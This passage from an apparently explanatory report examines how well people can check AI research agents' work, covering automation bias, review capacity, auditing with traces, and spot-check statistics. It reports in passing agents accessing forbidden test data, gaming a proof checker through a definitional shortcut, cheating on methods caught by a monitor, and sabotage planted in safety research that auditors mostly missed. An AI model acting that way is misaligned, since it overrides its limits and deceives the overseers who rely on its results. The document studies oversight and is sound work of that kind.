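The trial doesn't show how much of that loss is automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice. The errors may have misled the doctors who received flawed advice, but those doctors also missed out on help that the others received. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that 20 hours of AI training was not enough to prevent a large loss, but it can't show that training is useless, because every participant had it.

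This effect probably carries over to research review, because in both settings an educated person with limited time reads a fluent, plausible answer that she is free to reject. Its size is probably different, though. The doctors were solving the cases themselves, which is closer to centaur work than to reviewing a finished report. Each case was a short text whose answer experts had agreed on, and the doctors had about twelve minutes per case. A safety researcher may have days and can rerun the code, but she may also face thousands of lines of it and a question whose answer nobody knows.

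The source of the errors also matters. People wrote the doctors' errors to be clinically significant, whereas an agent's own mistakes might be more obvious, or much harder to spot because they fit the rest of its reasoning.

### Making a prediction first

A reviewer who writes down what she expects before seeing the agent's result can compare the two. She might predict a flip rate of 5% to 10%, or grade twenty replies herself. If the agent then reports 40%, she has a reason to look further.

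Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that had people make a decision before they saw an AI's suggestion. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the AI's answers, but participants gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. Reviewers who can choose their own tools may therefore avoid the designs that help most.

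*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 70 doctors, found less benefit from answering first. Some doctors diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's analysis, and others saw the analysis first. Those who answered first scored 82% after seeing the analysis, and those who saw it first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

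That is weak evidence against predictions, because the AI scored around 90% by itself, so a doctor who relied on it usually benefited, and nobody had planted errors in its advice. The trial would have to include wrong advice to show whether answering first helps people resist it.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answer could influence the AI. The system was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when the doctor answered first, the AI could see the answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. Their agreement can then look like an independent second opinion, although one may have copied the other. A researcher who records a prediction should keep it where the agent can't read it.

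Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first took only about 92 seconds longer per case, or 15%. Predicting a flip rate might take a minute, while grading enough replies to justify the prediction could take an hour. A prediction only helps a reviewer catch an error if the result differs from what she expected. If she expects 15%, and the Sydney bug raises the measured rate from the true 8% to 15%, the match will make her more confident in the wrong number.

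### Evidence before the summary

A reviewer who reads an agent's conclusion first can fit whatever she reads next to that conclusion. She could instead open a few raw replies and the grading code, decide what they show, and only then read the report. This seems sensible, but none of the experiments above compared the two orders for agents' research. The nearest evidence is the second Magentic-UI study, where participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. They caught the most errors with the specification, and took about a third longer.

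Reviewers often can't check a result because the evidence is missing or too long to read. Lotz and Wenzel say that the records of complex agents are usually too long for people to review, and that a model's own explanations don't reliably show how it reached its output. Of the 24 systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. An agent could select the relevant evidence, but the reviewer would then see only what the agent chose, and it might leave out replies it had misunderstood.

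### Planted errors and fresh reviewers

If people miss faults because faults are rare, a team can make faults more common by slipping known errors into the work. Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments support a version of this. Several attempts to make people less reluctant to report a rare target failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked. People kept up their better performance for a while after targets became rare again.

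If a team added 100 reports with planted errors to the 1,000 reports of which 10 are faulty, the share of faulty reports would rise to 10%. If the miss rate then fell from 30% to 16%, as in the picture experiment, reviewers would miss 1.6 real faults instead of 3. The team would have to build 100 convincing fakes, and its reviewers would have to read them, to catch between one and two more real faults. That could be worth the effort if the fault is a wrong conclusion about whether a model is safe to release, but not if it is a mislabelled chart. Short practice sessions would take less work.

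Planting errors has other drawbacks. Reviewers who expect faults raise more false alarms, which someone has to investigate. They may also get better at finding only the kinds of error that colleagues think of planting. And every planted error has to be removed before anyone builds on the work. Planting errors can also be used to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

Rotating reviewers has the weakest evidence. A new reviewer hasn't spent months watching the agent succeed, so she might trust it less, but no experiment seems to test this. The closest finding, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists as well established, is that complacency falls when people regularly take the task back from the machine. That suggests having the same researcher do one analysis in ten by hand, rather than replacing her. This takes time that the agent was meant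 to save, but it also keeps her in practice.

A reviewer who replaces her won't know that the team dropped a set of ambiguous questions in round two, or that this agent tends to overstate small effects. She may also assume that the previous reviewer checked the basics. *Trust or Verify?*, the registered plan for the trial with flawed advice, lists this spreading of responsibility as one possible reason people accept AI output uncritically, along with too much faith in technology and the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking.

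### A second opinion from other models

Giving reviewers cues about the AI's reliability is better supported than some of these remedies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light showing the average rating from three models of different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

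This differs from the Magentic-UI result, where coloured marks raised confidence without improving detection, probably because the marks came from different sources. The Magentic-UI ticks repeated what the agent said about itself, while the traffic light added information from models that hadn't written the advice. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, because the same doctors received both.

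A second opinion from other models takes only a few model calls per report, but it fails when all the models make the same mistake. The check then shows no problem, and a reviewer who has learned to rely on it may check less than she would have without it. Models are more likely to share a mistake on fuzzy tasks. They can learn the right diagnosis for a textbook case from the many people who know it, but there may be nobody who knows whether a new training method makes a model honest or only better at passing tests.

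### How would the bias differ between the three arrangements?

No experiment has compared automation bias across centaur work, human-directed work and agent-led work. The differences below are inferences from the mechanisms and from studies of related tasks.

In centaur work, the main danger is probably anchoring, which means that the first answer a person sees pulls her own answer towards it. She sees the AI's suggestions all day, often before she has formed a view. Consistent with this, raters who had AI help on the safety questions described earlier made mistakes more like the model's. The AI can also anchor on her, as it did on the doctors, so after an hour of conversation they may agree on a measure that neither would have chosen alone. But she handles the raw material herself, which gives her more chances to notice a fault that nobody flagged. Doing her part of a step before looking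 at the AI's version seems the most useful remedy and the one that takes the least extra effort, since she was going to do some of the work anyway.

Human-directed work should be more prone to approval by habit, because each checkpoint requires a decision, most results are fine, and a delay holds up the agents. After twenty approvals without a problem, the twenty-first gets little attention. The Magentic-UI participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked like one they would have followed themselves. At a checkpoint, the person directing the project is often reviewing her own process, because she approved the plan. That makes it easier for her to notice that an agent has departed from the plan than that it carried out the plan incorrectly. Seeing some of the evidence before the summary would help her catch mistakes in execution, as would an occasional planted error if the project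 has enough checkpoints to make it worthwhile.

Agent-led work makes reviewers both complacent and overloaded. More reports arrive at once than anyone can read closely, and the reviewer has other work to do. She didn't see the agents make their choices, and one Magentic-UI participant found it hard to go back to something they hadn't checked at the time. If the agents are good, faults are also rare. People in the flight simulator and the picture searches missed the most under similar conditions.

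But a reviewer at the end took no part in the project and has no plan of her own to defend, so she may see at once that the question was a poor one. A spot check also limits the overload, because she can spend a whole day on two reports instead of an hour on each of twelve. She loses that benefit if she reads all twelve summaries to choose the two, since she will probably pick the ones that look suspicious and miss the plausible errors.

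## How much of the agents' work can people check?

People can closely check only a small part of what a team of agents produces. In trials, research reviewers also missed most of the errors planted in the work they reviewed. Human review therefore currently removes only a small share of the errors in agents' work.

### Why can checking cost more than producing?

People can quickly check some of an agent's work, such as whether a script computes a flip rate correctly. Checking an agent's claim that a new training method made a model less sycophantic takes far longer, because the researcher has to rule out every way the agent could have gone wrong in reaching it. She has to find out how the agent made the training data, whether any of it overlapped with the sycophancy test, how many failed versions the agent left out of its report, and what the model's replies look like.

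A researcher who does the work herself comes to understand most of it as she goes. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that when a result took months to produce, nobody could put their name to more work than they understood. Agents remove that limit. They also work in parallel, so a team can double its output by paying for more computing, while its senior researcher has no more time to read it.

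Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimisation at Purdue University, had this problem with their own agents. They gave ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers, some software, and an instruction to keep making correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, 22 of them fully drafted, and eight proposed laboratory programmes. The write-ups came to 1,699 pages.

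The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that checking all 53 items would take one person about 160 working days. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their safety researchers, the checking would cost about $190,000, roughly twelve times the pay-per-use cost of producing the work.

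The estimate assumes that checking each item takes three working days, but nobody has measured this. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too short for a careful check, though an expert might reject a weak draft in an hour. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. Their work was mostly theoretical, so a reviewer can check much of it without running experiments, whereas checking a safety experiment may require retraining a model.

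A quick check can miss flaws in the agents' work. In one case, the agents built a program that calculated limits on the best possible answers to optimisation problems and produced certificates that a separate program could check. They reported certified limits for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the certificates passed a recheck. None of the limits was found to be false, but anyone who had trusted the checker would have accepted 81 results without a valid justification. After repairs, the agents certified limits for 203 problems.

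Other projects have also required a lot of sorting. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an AI screening of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and only 13, or about one in 15, were meaningful answers to the problem.

They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among those who said AI saves them time, 46% lose over a quarter of the saved time to checking its output. Most of them presumably still save time overall. But the survey measured how long they spent checking, and a scientist can check an AI's output for hours and still miss its errors.

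### How many errors does review remove?

The number of errors that survive review depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong when the agents finish, *c* the verified share, and *s* the reviewer sensitivity, which is the probability that a reviewer who examines a faulty claim notices the fault. She catches an error only if she examines the claim and also notices what is wrong with it, which happens for a fraction *c* × *s* of the errors. If the team fixes every error she finds, the surviving error rate is

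p(1 − cs)

Suppose agents make 1,000 claims and 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer checks 200 of the claims, about 20 of which are wrong. If she notices 30% of those errors, she catches six. The other 94 errors remain, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.4%.

The table shows the surviving error rate for other combinations, still starting from 10%.

| Share of claims checked | Reviewer notices 30% of faults | Reviewer notices 80% of faults |
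|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 7.0% | 2.0% |

If 10% of the agents' claims are wrong and a reviewer notices 30% of the errors she reads, checking every claim would still leave 7% wrong. If the agents made half as many errors, checking only a fifth of their claims would leave 4.7% wrong. Better agents, or better automatic tests before human review, can therefore reduce errors more than extra hours of weak review.

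Checking more claims also leaves the reviewer less time for each one, so higher coverage tends to mean lower sensitivity. Suppose she has 20 hours for 100 claims. She could spend 12 minutes on every claim and perhaps notice 5% of the faults, which would remove 5% of the errors. Or she could spend two hours on each of ten claims and notice 60% of their faults, which would remove 6%. Spending longer on each claim is worthwhile as long as it increases the number of faults she finds per hour. If the agents then deliver 1,000 claims, the deeper review covers only 1% of them in the same 20 hours and removes 0.6% of the errors.

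The formula assumes that the reviewer chooses which claims to check without knowing which are likely to be wrong, so a reviewer who can spot likely errors will do better than the formula predicts. It also assumes that every correction works and that she never changes a correct claim to a wrong one. Finally, it treats the three quantities as independent, although automation bias links them. When agents make fewer errors, reviewers tend to notice a smaller share of those that remain.

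### What happens when output outgrows the reviewers?

Software companies have already faced this problem. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied one company before and after it introduced a "2x" mandate for its developers.

At one company, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout. According to He and colleagues, the company kept pace by letting more work skip human review, since its reviewers didn't get faster.

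Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A revert is a rough sign that something went wrong, so this is some evidence that the company lost little quality by reviewing less. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and people notice a broken login page much sooner than a wrong conclusion about a model's honesty.

Allowing for size, the AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments from people than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. Developers may have used AI for harder changes, which could explain the difference.

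In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the number of comments human reviewers leave per thousand lines of changed code has roughly halved since early 2024, based on at least 54,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Reviewers may be paying less attention, as the paper suggests, or agents may be writing longer code with less in it to comment on. The rate also fell for code with no detectable AI involvement, which makes the second explanation less convincing.

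AI review tools may not relieve the pressure on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared developers' use of AI review with how much they struggled with the volume of work, and its results don't support the idea that AI review solves the problem. The comparison can't show that the tools are useless, though, because the study's interviews suggest that teams with too much to review may be more likely to adopt them.

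*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the work and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing outputs for errors. The paper separates the oversight an organisation achieves from its capacity for oversight, because an organisation may not use all the people and tools it has. Suppose a safety team needs to check 200 claims a month, has time for 60 and checks 40. Its gap is 160 claims, and working to full capacity would only reduce it to 140.

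Automation could narrow or widen the gap between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents can take over routine coding, which frees researchers to review. They also leave far more detailed records than people do, and a company can monitor them constantly, which its staff would not accept. But agents also produce more work per hour for people to review, and some of their results may be hard for people to understand. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could use the freed time to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

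They don't claim to know which effects are larger. They propose that companies record how researchers spend their time and later check how well their oversight worked, though they expect the later check to take companies the most effort. At least in the company that He and colleagues studied, the need for review grew much faster than the amount of review people did.

### How many faults do reviewers notice?

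Medical journals tested their reviewers long before research agents existed. Fiona Godlee, William Baxt and Sara Schroter each led a trial in which reviewers received a manuscript with planted errors or weaknesses. The table gives the results as Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise them.

| Trial | Reviewers | Planted faults | Found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
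| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 major errors | About a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 522 | 9 major errors | 2.6 (29%) |

In Godlee's trial, 16% of the reviewers found none of the weaknesses. In Baxt's, 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, the kind of error that would matter most in a safety paper. Schroter's team tried short training packages, which helped only modestly. The 30% in the earlier calculation is therefore a fair estimate for an ordinary journal reviewer with an ordinary manuscript.

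Reviewers of an agent's work may have the trace as well as the manuscript. Queen and colleagues tested how much the trace from their DiscoveryAgent system helps reviewers, first with an AI auditor and then with people.

The AI test used 50 claims from the final report of a project on classifying stars. Researchers altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better, for example by inflating a number or deleting a caveat, and repeated this with five different selections. An auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol then had to identify the claims that misrepresented the research. Its F1 score combines the share of altered claims it flagged with the share of its flags that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

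The auditor scored 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the trace the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims. This is unsurprising, since a well-chosen false number is hard to tell from a true one without looking up the original.

A trace also has to be easy to search. Auditors did worse with the records of two other research systems. One altered report omitted the warning that the agents had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was still in the trace but scattered across separate experiments, and all three auditors given that report missed the omission.

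These scores measure whether a report matches its record, not whether the research was good, as Queen and colleagues acknowledge. In the biology project described earlier, the agents grouped genes by the first letters of their names. This method made no biological sense, but a report that described it accurately would have passed the test.

The test with people was much smaller. Queen and colleagues had AI models write a research paper about an earlier stage of the protein project and insert 36 errors that misrepresented the results. They had already discarded planned errors that were obvious or almost impossible to find in an hour, which was how long each of the eight participants had to review the paper. Four participants, chosen at random, got the paper and the code and weren't allowed to use AI tools. The other four also got the trace and an audit agent that could search it and answer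 questions.

| Average per person | Paper and code | Paper, code, trace and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Queen and colleagues say that people with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as the other group. That ratio compares 14 findings with one, so one more finding in the other group would have halved it. The comparison also can't separate the value of the trace from the value of having an AI assistant. A third group with an ordinary coding agent and no trace would have helped, and would be closer to how most researchers now work.

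Even so, a difference this large is unlikely to be luck alone, and the audit agent clearly helped some people. But the better group still found only about a tenth of the planted errors per person. Its four members made 14 finds in total, so all four missed at least 22 of the 36 errors. If a reviewer who caught errors at this rate examined every claim in a body of work with a 10% error rate, she would reduce that rate only to 9%. She would presumably catch more errors with a week than with an hour.

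The audit agent could be wrong too. It told one participant that a statistic was inconsistent, then withdrew the claim when the participant pointed to a figure in the paper. Some of the other problems participants reported may have been false alarms, or real faults that nobody had planted.

Auditors with AI help and 90 minutes per project fully identified 17% of the flaws planted in AI safety research projects (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

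Audits can also uncover serious faults that nobody planted. In the autonomous protein project, an audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data, which the agents had been told to avoid, and identified the round in which they had downloaded it. Because DiscoveryAgent saves its state as it runs, the team could return to the end of round five, block the sources of the data, and rerun the later rounds. Further audits found no more access to the test data.

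A reviewer who had only the paper would have seen a good score and had little reason to doubt it. The case also shows a limit of counting claims one by one, because a leak of test data can undermine every claim that relies on the score. An hour spent on the file that reveals the leak can therefore be more useful than a week spent checking the numbers in the results section.

### Can other agents do the checking?

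Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in their collection before any person had looked at the work. The two researchers didn't review the same material independently, so they can't say whether people would have caught those errors too. But AI review is cheap enough to cover everything, which gives it a large advantage. If 10% of claims are wrong, AI review that removes half of the errors leaves 5% wrong, while a person who checks every claim and catches 30% of the errors leaves 7%.

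Adding enough AI reviewers would catch almost all faults if each reviewer missed faults independently of the others. If each noticed 30% of faults, for example, 49% of faults would escape two reviewers and only 4% would escape nine.

AI reviewers are rarely that independent. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study called *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which nine AI judges from seven families of models made the same errors so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A standard formula shows how this happens. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r* (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), the panel is worth

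n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For nine judges to be worth two, *r* must be about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel can never be worth more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3 independent judges, even if the team adds a thousand more.

The judges' errors are related partly because developers train their models on similar data. If the published literature contains a common misunderstanding about sycophancy tests, several models may have learned it. The judges may also all read the same misleading sentence in a report. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which a single misleading document changed research agents' conclusions in about half the cases. Models also tend to rate their own output too highly, which is a problem when the same model does the research and reviews it.

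Human reviewers are less alike. Across 48 studies, agreement between reviewers of the same manuscript averaged 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that a second person often notices different things.

A team therefore gains more from a different kind of check than from another copy of the same reviewer. Gusev and Bernal Neira used one company's models to check work by another company's models. They think this made the errors less similar, but not independent. Rerunning the code is an even more different check, because the result doesn't depend on what the reviewer believes the answer should be.

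A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In one swarm of research agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. A safety researcher has the same problem when she reruns the script that measures the flip rate. She can confirm that it gives 15% again, but if the script contains the Sydney bug, the rerun repeats the mistake.

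AI reviewers also seem to be better at finding some faults than others. In studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, automated checkers with access to the logs caught nearly all planted failures in running code, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation. These results may not hold for newer models. If they do, AI review will remove many of the clear-cut errors, and human reviewers may catch an even lower share of the fewer, harder ones that remain.

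The verified share counts only what a person has examined, so AI review doesn't raise it. A paper that has passed nine AI reviews but that no person has examined has a verified share of zero. It may still be more accurate than a paper that a tired colleague has read closely, but no person on the team will have checked the AI reviewers' judgement.

### What verified share does each arrangement allow?

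Nobody seems to have measured what share of safety research people verify under each of the three arrangements. The table uses invented figures to show how the arrangements might differ. In it, a person can trace about 20 claims a week when checking is most of her job, and 12 when she also does part of the research. In every column, 10% of claims are wrong, and she notices 30% of the faults in the claims she examines.

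| | Centaur work | Human-directed work | Agent-led work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per week | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Claims a person traces | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Verified share | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Surviving error rate | 8.2% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Wrong claims left per week | 1.6 | 9.4 | 99 |

The verified share falls from 60% to 2%, but the surviving error rate rises by less than two percentage points. The number of claims reviewers examine matters much less when they miss most of the faults. The stronger argument for centaur work is that someone who handles the raw replies may notice more faults. If she caught 80% of the faults in the claims she checked, instead of 30%, the surviving error rate in the first column would fall to 5.2%. Such an improvement is plausible, but no experiment has shown it for research, and the safety raters described earlier tended to adopt the AI's mistakes when they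 had its help.

The 60% also depends on what she does with the AI's share of the work. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79.0% of accepted pull requests co-written by a person and an AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Co-written pull requests from people with little ownership of the code were accepted faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. When no one else reviews a pull request, the only human check is whatever the co-author did while writing, and the pull request doesn't show how much that was. If she accepted every suggestion without reading it, the verified share is close to zero.

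In human-directed work, the share of the agents' work that a person verifies depends on what they open at each checkpoint. DiscoveryAgent's economics project had 160 queries, and the economist chose a new direction six times. If she had traced three query reports to their evidence each time, she would have verified 18 of the 160, or 11%. An audit agent could help her trace more reports in the same time, but she would rely on it to choose the relevant evidence and would have to open some of the files herself for the claims to count as verified.

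People do the smallest share of the work when agents lead the research. In their comparison of research styles, Feng and Liu assign quality control to people when agents work under human direction, but to "AI (or none)" when agents do everything. They describe accountability in the latter case as unclear.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite two projects in which people reviewed only some of the output. A Google system called ScientistTwo produced 86 machine learning papers, and human reviewers read 33 of them, or 38%. Another system selected 77 mathematical results, and experts reviewed 15, or 19%. These figures are upper limits on the verified share, because a reviewer can read and score a paper without tracing its claims to the evidence. Both teams also had a special reason to look closely because they were trying to show that their system worked. A team that uses agents every day would probably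 read less.

A team can raise its verified share by asking its agents for fewer claims. If it asks for 100 claims instead of 1,000 and still traces 20, the share rises from 2% to 20%. The reviewer finds no more errors, because she examines the same number of claims, but the number of unexamined claims that colleagues might build on falls from 980 to 80.

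## What does a spot check prove?

A clean spot check can rule out a high fault rate, but it can't show that the agents' work has no faults. The rate it rules out depends as much on the reviewer's ability to spot faults as on the number of items she reads.

### The chance of noticing at least one fault

If a reviewer picks one item at random, it is faulty with probability *p*, the fault rate. If it is faulty, she notices with probability *s*, her sensitivity. So she finds a fault in that item with probability *ps* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. If the items are independent, she finds nothing in *n* of them with probability (1 − ps)^n. Her chance of noticing at least one fault is therefore

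1 − (1 − ps)^n

In the August study, an AI monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' methods. Suppose 2.4% is the true fault rate in some body of work, and a person reads 50 items from it. If she never misses a fault, she has a 70% chance of noticing at least one. If she notices 30% of faults, which is about the share of planted errors that journal reviewers caught, her chance is 30%. To have a 95% chance, she would need to read 124 items if she never misses a fault, or 415 if she notices 30% of them.

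A team rarely knows its fault rate in advance. Vets have the same difficulty when they try to show that a country's cattle are free from an infection (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). They choose a "design prevalence", a low level of infection they want to detect, and use the same formula to work out how likely their survey was to detect infection at that level. A safety team could use the lowest fault rate that would change its decision as its design prevalence.

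The formula slightly understates the chance of finding a fault when the sample is a large part of a small batch. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* uses the example of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. If three of 100 reports are faulty and a perfect reviewer reads half of them, her chance of finding at least one is 88%, while the formula gives 78%. The difference is smaller for a reviewer who notices 30% of faults. Her chance is 39%, while the formula gives 36%. Even if she read all 100 reports, she would have a 34% chance of missing all three faults.

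### What can she say after a clean sample?

Suppose she reads 50 items and finds nothing wrong. She can ask how high the fault rate would have to be for such a clean sample to turn up only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − ps)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

If a reviewer who catches every fault finds none in a random sample of *n* items, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fault rate is about 3/*n*. This approximation works well above about 30 items. For 50 items, the exact bound is 5.8%. If the reviewer catches only 30% of faults, dividing by 0.3 raises the bound to about 19%.

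These figures are 95% upper bounds. A bound of 19% means that if the true fault rate were higher than 19%, a sample with this few faults would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 19%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the bound for small drug trials, where the test that detects the side effect takes the place of the reviewer. In its example, seven patients take a treatment meant to protect their hearing during chemotherapy, and none loses any hearing. With 90% confidence, the researchers can say only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%, the rate they would expect without the treatment. For any claim that a trial found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients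 they followed, and for how long.

In *AutoAnalysis*, an automated review of experiments on people working with AI, an audit agent rechecked the figures that another agent had extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. If the audit agent never misses a mistake, up to 9.5% of papers could still contain one (at 95% confidence). If it notices only 30% of mistakes, up to 32% could. The researchers had also checked 30 papers at each step themselves. They call this a sanity check, not a formal reliability study, which seems right for samples of this size.

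To get the bound on the fault rate down to 1%, a perfect reviewer has to read about 300 items without finding a fault. A reviewer who notices 30% of faults has to read about 1,000. At an hour per item, the second reviewer would need 25 weeks of full-time reading.

A team's conclusion from a clean sample should also depend on what it believed before. Suppose it thought there was a 50% chance that the agents' work had a fault rate of 2.4%, and a 50% chance that it had no faults. If a reviewer who catches every fault checks 50 items and finds none, the chance that the work is faulty falls to 23%. If the reviewer catches only 30% of faults, it falls to 41%, which is a small change for a week or more of review.

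A reviewer who finds a fault can't correct it and then treat the sample as clean, because the correction fixes only that item and leaves the unread ones as they were. One fault in 50 items raises the upper bound on the fault rate from 5.8% to 9.1% for a reviewer who notices every fault. For one who notices only 30% of faults, the bound is about 30%.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

For decades, factories have accepted or rejected large batches by testing a small random sample from each. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, credits Dodge and Romig with popularising the method, which the US military first applied to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so the military couldn't test them all.

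A sampling plan of this kind sets how many items to inspect and how many defective ones to allow, as *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. Suppose a safety team reads 50 reports from a batch and accepts the batch only if it finds no faults. The table gives the chance that the team accepts the batch.

| True fault rate | Reviewer notices every fault | Reviewer notices 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 86% |
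| 2.4% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 22% |

With a perfect reviewer, the plan rejects almost every bad batch, but also 39% of batches in which only 1% of reports are faulty. With the weaker reviewer, it accepts more than 20% of batches in which 10% of reports are faulty.

Acceptance sampling suits bullets better than research. An inspector can tell whether a bullet fires, but two experts may disagree about whether a safety conclusion is faulty. The bullets in a lot also come from the same process, while an agent's work can change whenever the team changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Last month's clean sample may therefore be weak evidence about this month's reports. NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not for estimating its quality, so readers can't tell how many faults a batch contains just from knowing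 that it passed.

Dodge also wanted inspectors to check less when earlier inspections had shown good quality. That saves a lot of work if the inspections are reliable, but an agent may have a good record only because its reviewers were complacent.

### Errors that come in groups

All of these calculations treat each item as a separate chance to find a fault, but in agents' work the same fault often affects many items. If 50 experiments use the same grading script and it contains the Sydney bug, all 50 flip rates are wrong. If the script is fine, the 50 clean results are evidence about only that one script.

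Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect, the same correction that reduced nine AI judges to about two independent votes. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives it as

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where *b* is the number of items sampled from each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the sample size by *D* gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative. In one of his examples, a charity asks every household in a village whether it still uses a donated stove. There are 75 households in each village and ρ is 0.2, so *D* is 15.8, and a whole village is worth fewer than five independent households.

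Suppose a reviewer reads 50 reports, ten from each of five projects, and ρ is 0.5. *D* is then 5.5, and the effective sample is about nine reports. If all 50 are clean and she never misses a fault, her upper bound is about 28%, not 5.8%. If ρ is 1, she has in effect read five reports, and the bound is 45%. The design effect measures the precision of an average, so when ρ is between 0 and 1 it is only a rough guide to the chance of finding at least one fault.

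Nobody seems to have measured ρ for agents' errors. Stevenson says that values above 0.4 are uncommon for diseases, but a shared script can push ρ close to 1. In the August study, agents could copy and extend each other's code, and almost all of their sycophancy methods used the same basic idea. If a reviewer can't tell whether that idea is flawed after reading some of the methods, reading more of them adds little evidence. Sharing also seems to have made the agents better. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents that couldn't read each other's results closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 23.3% for those that could, although each figure comes from a single run. So a team might not want to stop its agents from sharing just to make their errors independent.

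A reviewer has more than one chance to notice a fault that recurs across reports. If ten of the reports she reads contain the same grading bug and she has an independent 30% chance of noticing it in each, she has a 97% chance of catching it at least once. But if she misses it because she doesn't know that this kind of grading can fail, she will probably miss it in all ten.

She can learn more from 50 reports by taking each from a different project, which brings *D* down to 1. This takes longer because she has to learn how each project works before she can judge its report. She should also read the shared script carefully once, because sampling its results is not a good substitute.

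### Which items should she read?

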